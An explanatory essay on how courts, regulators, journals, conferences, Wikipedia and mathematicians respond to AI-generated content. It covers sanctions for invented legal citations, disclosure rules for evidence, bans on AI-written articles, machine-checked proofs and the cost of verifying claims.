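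The judgment, handed down on 29 October, does not mention AI or explain how the citation arose, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). It also mentions no further action against the prosecutor. That is a weak deterrent, especially as the Crown Prosecution Service had admitted in July to putting AI-invented cases before the same court in an extradition appeal. The errors in that appeal were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the outcome.

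### Who is responsible inside a law firm

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case that tested whether a firm's AI policy protects it when one of its lawyers files false quotations. A lawyer used an AI search tool to revise a brief, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. After the other side complained that some quotations were invented, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

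The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. The judge spared the firm because of these safeguards and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. His clients had already won the underlying dispute. The judge penalized him for signing something he had not checked, and the penalty would have applied equally to an unchecked draft by a human assistant.

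In the Nebraska divorce case, the Delaware case and the challenge to the prosecutor, the opposing side found the errors. Lawyers have a strong motive to check their opponents' citations, which gives courts someone to verify claims that most other institutions lack. This works less well when the opponent has no lawyer or doesn't have time to check.

### Where English courts may refuse AI

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, published recommendations on AI in October 2026. The recommendations, which are not yet rules, treat lawyers' arguments, expert reports and witness statements differently, and the differences roughly match how easily other people can check each one.

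Suppose a dispute over repairs to the railway station's footbridge reaches court. A lawyer cites a precedent, an engineer reports on the rust, and a retired porter remembers that the footbridge was already unsafe in 1961.

| Material | How others could check it | Recommended rule |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's precedent | Look it up and read it | No declaration about AI, but the lawyer is responsible for accuracy |
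| The engineer's report | Test the measurements and reasoning | Declare any AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |
| The porter's memory | Question him, often with no record to compare | Declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance |

The council's recommendations therefore combine all three responses. For legal arguments, it would keep the existing arrangement. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council rejected a general duty for lawyers to name the AI tools they use. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, reports that it also declined to make parties ask permission to use AI. The council wants experts to disclose their use of AI. It would exclude AI-written substance from the evidence of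 witnesses of fact, but would not ban any particular tool.

This pattern fits the idea that institutions are strictest where they can't check, but the rule on witnesses is only partly about the risk of error. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the working group's reason for the rule was to ensure that witnesses give evidence in their own words. Even if a chatbot wrote a completely accurate account of the footbridge, the porter could not use it as his statement, because the court wants to know what he remembers.

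Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a criminal case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most tear-jerking statement possible, to achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his sentence, but the judges condemned the method and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A reader of the statement could not have separated the mother's feelings from the software's additions. The transcript and the prompt revealed the problem, but a court will rarely see either.

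A witness's declaration that AI did not influence his statement is also hard to check. It mainly makes him responsible if it turns out to be false.

### Journals, conferences and Wikipedia

Publishers also tend to make the author responsible, but they seldom have an opposing party looking for errors. The journal *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then began to allow it that November, provided that authors disclosed it and answered for its accuracy. The machine-learning conference ICLR adopted similar conditions for its 2026 meeting and warned that false statements from a language model, including invented references, could lead to rejection without review.

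Other organizers have treated invented references as a smaller matter. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported more than 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The organizers replied that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The High Court reasoned similarly about the invented precedent, but its judges also examined the legal principles. A conference that keeps a paper without checking the claims that cited invented references still accepts those claims as it did before the problem was found.

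Giving authors a duty does little if nobody checks whether they have met it. Zhao and colleagues found in an audit that most fabricated references in biology preprints remained in the journal versions. The organizers of ACL 2026 did some of that checking themselves by searching accepted papers for citations of nonexistent works before publication.

In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The moderators said that AI had made such papers quick to write and that they could not keep up with the volume. The rule also applies to papers written without AI. It moves the work of assessing these papers to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also short of time.

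Wikipedia has come closest to refusing AI-written text altogether. In August 2025, editors of its English edition allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a chatbot's output, such as references to nonexistent works. In March 2026, the editors prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for basic copy-editing and translation. A volunteer may need hours to read the sources for a plausible article that a chatbot wrote in seconds, which makes it hard to judge each AI-written claim individually. In principle, editors could have done so under Wikipedia's existing rule, which requires a reliable published source for anything that readers might challenge.

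The ban also helps to keep Wikipedia usable as a record for checking chatbots' claims, since AI-written articles would make circular support more likely.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can accept an AI system's proof without trusting the system or the person using it if the proof is written in a language that a computer can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and it was 17 million lines long in one such language, Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks.

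The proof would fill 425,000 pages at 40 lines a page. Reading it at a page a minute, without a break, would take about 295 days. If people had needed to read every line before accepting it, its status would probably have stayed unresolved for years.

A much smaller example shows how the check works. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Call the numbers *a* and *b*. Because they are even, *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*.
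2. Then *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n*.
3. This equals 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number, so it is even.

The first step uses the definition of "even", the second substitutes equal quantities, and the third uses a rule of arithmetic already proved in Lean's library. Lean confirms that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by permitted rules. If someone wrote 2(*m* + *n* + 1) in the third step, the check would fail.

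Checking a formal proof differs from comparing a claim with an outside record, which may be missing or wrong. The proof contains, or refers to, everything the checker needs, so no step stays unresolved for lack of a record. The checker also examines every step instead of a sample. A failed check shows only that this proof doesn't establish the theorem. The theorem may still be true, just as a historical claim may be true when its record is missing.

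People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. If someone defined "even" as "divisible by 1", Lean would accept a valid proof that every whole number is even. For the Riemann hypothesis, readers need to compare the definitions and the final statement with the accepted ones, and check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. This is a comparison with a record, but it covers only a very small part of the 17 million lines.

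Checking a proof in Lean also takes roughly the same effort whoever wrote it. A court relies partly on a lawyer's signature because checking every citation is slow. Mathematicians can rerun the program, so the author's reputation matters much less. Most other claims can't be proved this way. A program can prove that a conclusion follows from stated premises, but no proof from axioms could establish whether the first stationmaster had been a ship's carpenter.

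### What a checked proof leaves out

Some mathematicians have objections that remain even when every claim can be checked. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the race to solve famous ones harms mathematics.

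A proof can be correct without showing mathematicians which ideas made it work or where else they could use them. Lean can't test for this, because understanding depends on the people reading the proof. A proof that people can't yet follow may still help them, since they can study it knowing it is correct and look for a shorter version. To find out whether that happens often enough to outweigh the harm, we would have to study how mathematicians learn, because checking more proofs wouldn't tell us.

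The statement came two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it was not a reaction to that result. It shows that experts can object to a use of AI while accepting that its answers are correct. A survey that recorded their objections as low trust in AI would miss this distinction.

### Distrust of AI, distrust of its users, or the cost of checking

Some judges have criticized the technology itself. Bot Mutiny describes an insolvency judge who examined a junior solicitor's chat logs, found that the chatbot had produced nonsense, and wrote that AI could be "wholly unreliable". It also quotes Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, who fears that people will gradually lose the ability to tell when AI is wrong.

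But judges also use AI. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* describes how some have it suggest what to remove when they anonymize a judgment. The judge writes the judgment first, accepts or rejects each suggestion, and remains responsible for the final version. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that Sir Colin Birss, the incoming Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, expects the judiciary's approach to AI to be "cautious but positive". The courts probably still have some trust in AI, since judges use it on private information about families.

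The sanctions are better explained by distrust of careless users than by distrust of AI. The Nebraska judges applied rules that predate chatbots, and the Delaware judge punished the lawyer who had signed the brief but not the firm that had trained him. Because the duty to verify is old, enforcing it is not evidence that trust in AI has fallen.

The work of checking explains more of the new measures. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Guardian that judges now receive rambling 60-page documents from people using AI where a lawyer would have written three pages. Rose (2026) reports in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* that Birss has suggested a strict page limit for people who represent themselves. A limit would reduce the number of claims a judge has to check, though it would not make AI more accurate.

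The same cost explains why courts need penalties. Suppose a brief cites 30 authorities and each takes 10 minutes to check. The lawyer who files it can check them all in five hours. If he doesn't, his opponent and the judge may each spend five hours doing it, so skipping the check saves him five hours and costs other people ten. If he thinks only about money, he will check when:

chance of being caught × penalty > cost of checking

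If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and checking takes five hours, it costs him $1,500. With a $2,500 penalty like the one in Delaware, he would check only if he thought the chance of being caught was above 60%. If the penalty were a suspension that cost him $50,000 in income, a 3% chance would be enough. The five hours, the $300 rate and the $50,000 loss are invented, and most lawyers also care about their reputation and their clients. But the calculation shows why small fines may not be enough when errors are hard to detect.

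The threat of suspension doesn't work on people who have no professional licence. In Lee's UK tracker, 64% of entries involve people representing themselves, and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. These are shares of a collection, so they don't show which group makes more errors, but professional discipline doesn't apply to most of the recorded incidents. This is one reason why the Civil Justice Council called for urgent guidance on self-represented people. Courts can still fine people who represent themselves. In 2024, a Missouri court ordered one to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal fees for a filing with 22 fictitious citations, a case that the Nebraska judges cite.

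Better checking tools would help show which of these explanations is right. If a restriction exists mainly because checking takes too much work, institutions should relax it once software can reliably compare every claim with its source. Restrictions based on distrust of AI might last longer. The rule on witness statements should not change, because a court would still want the porter's own memory of the footbridge.
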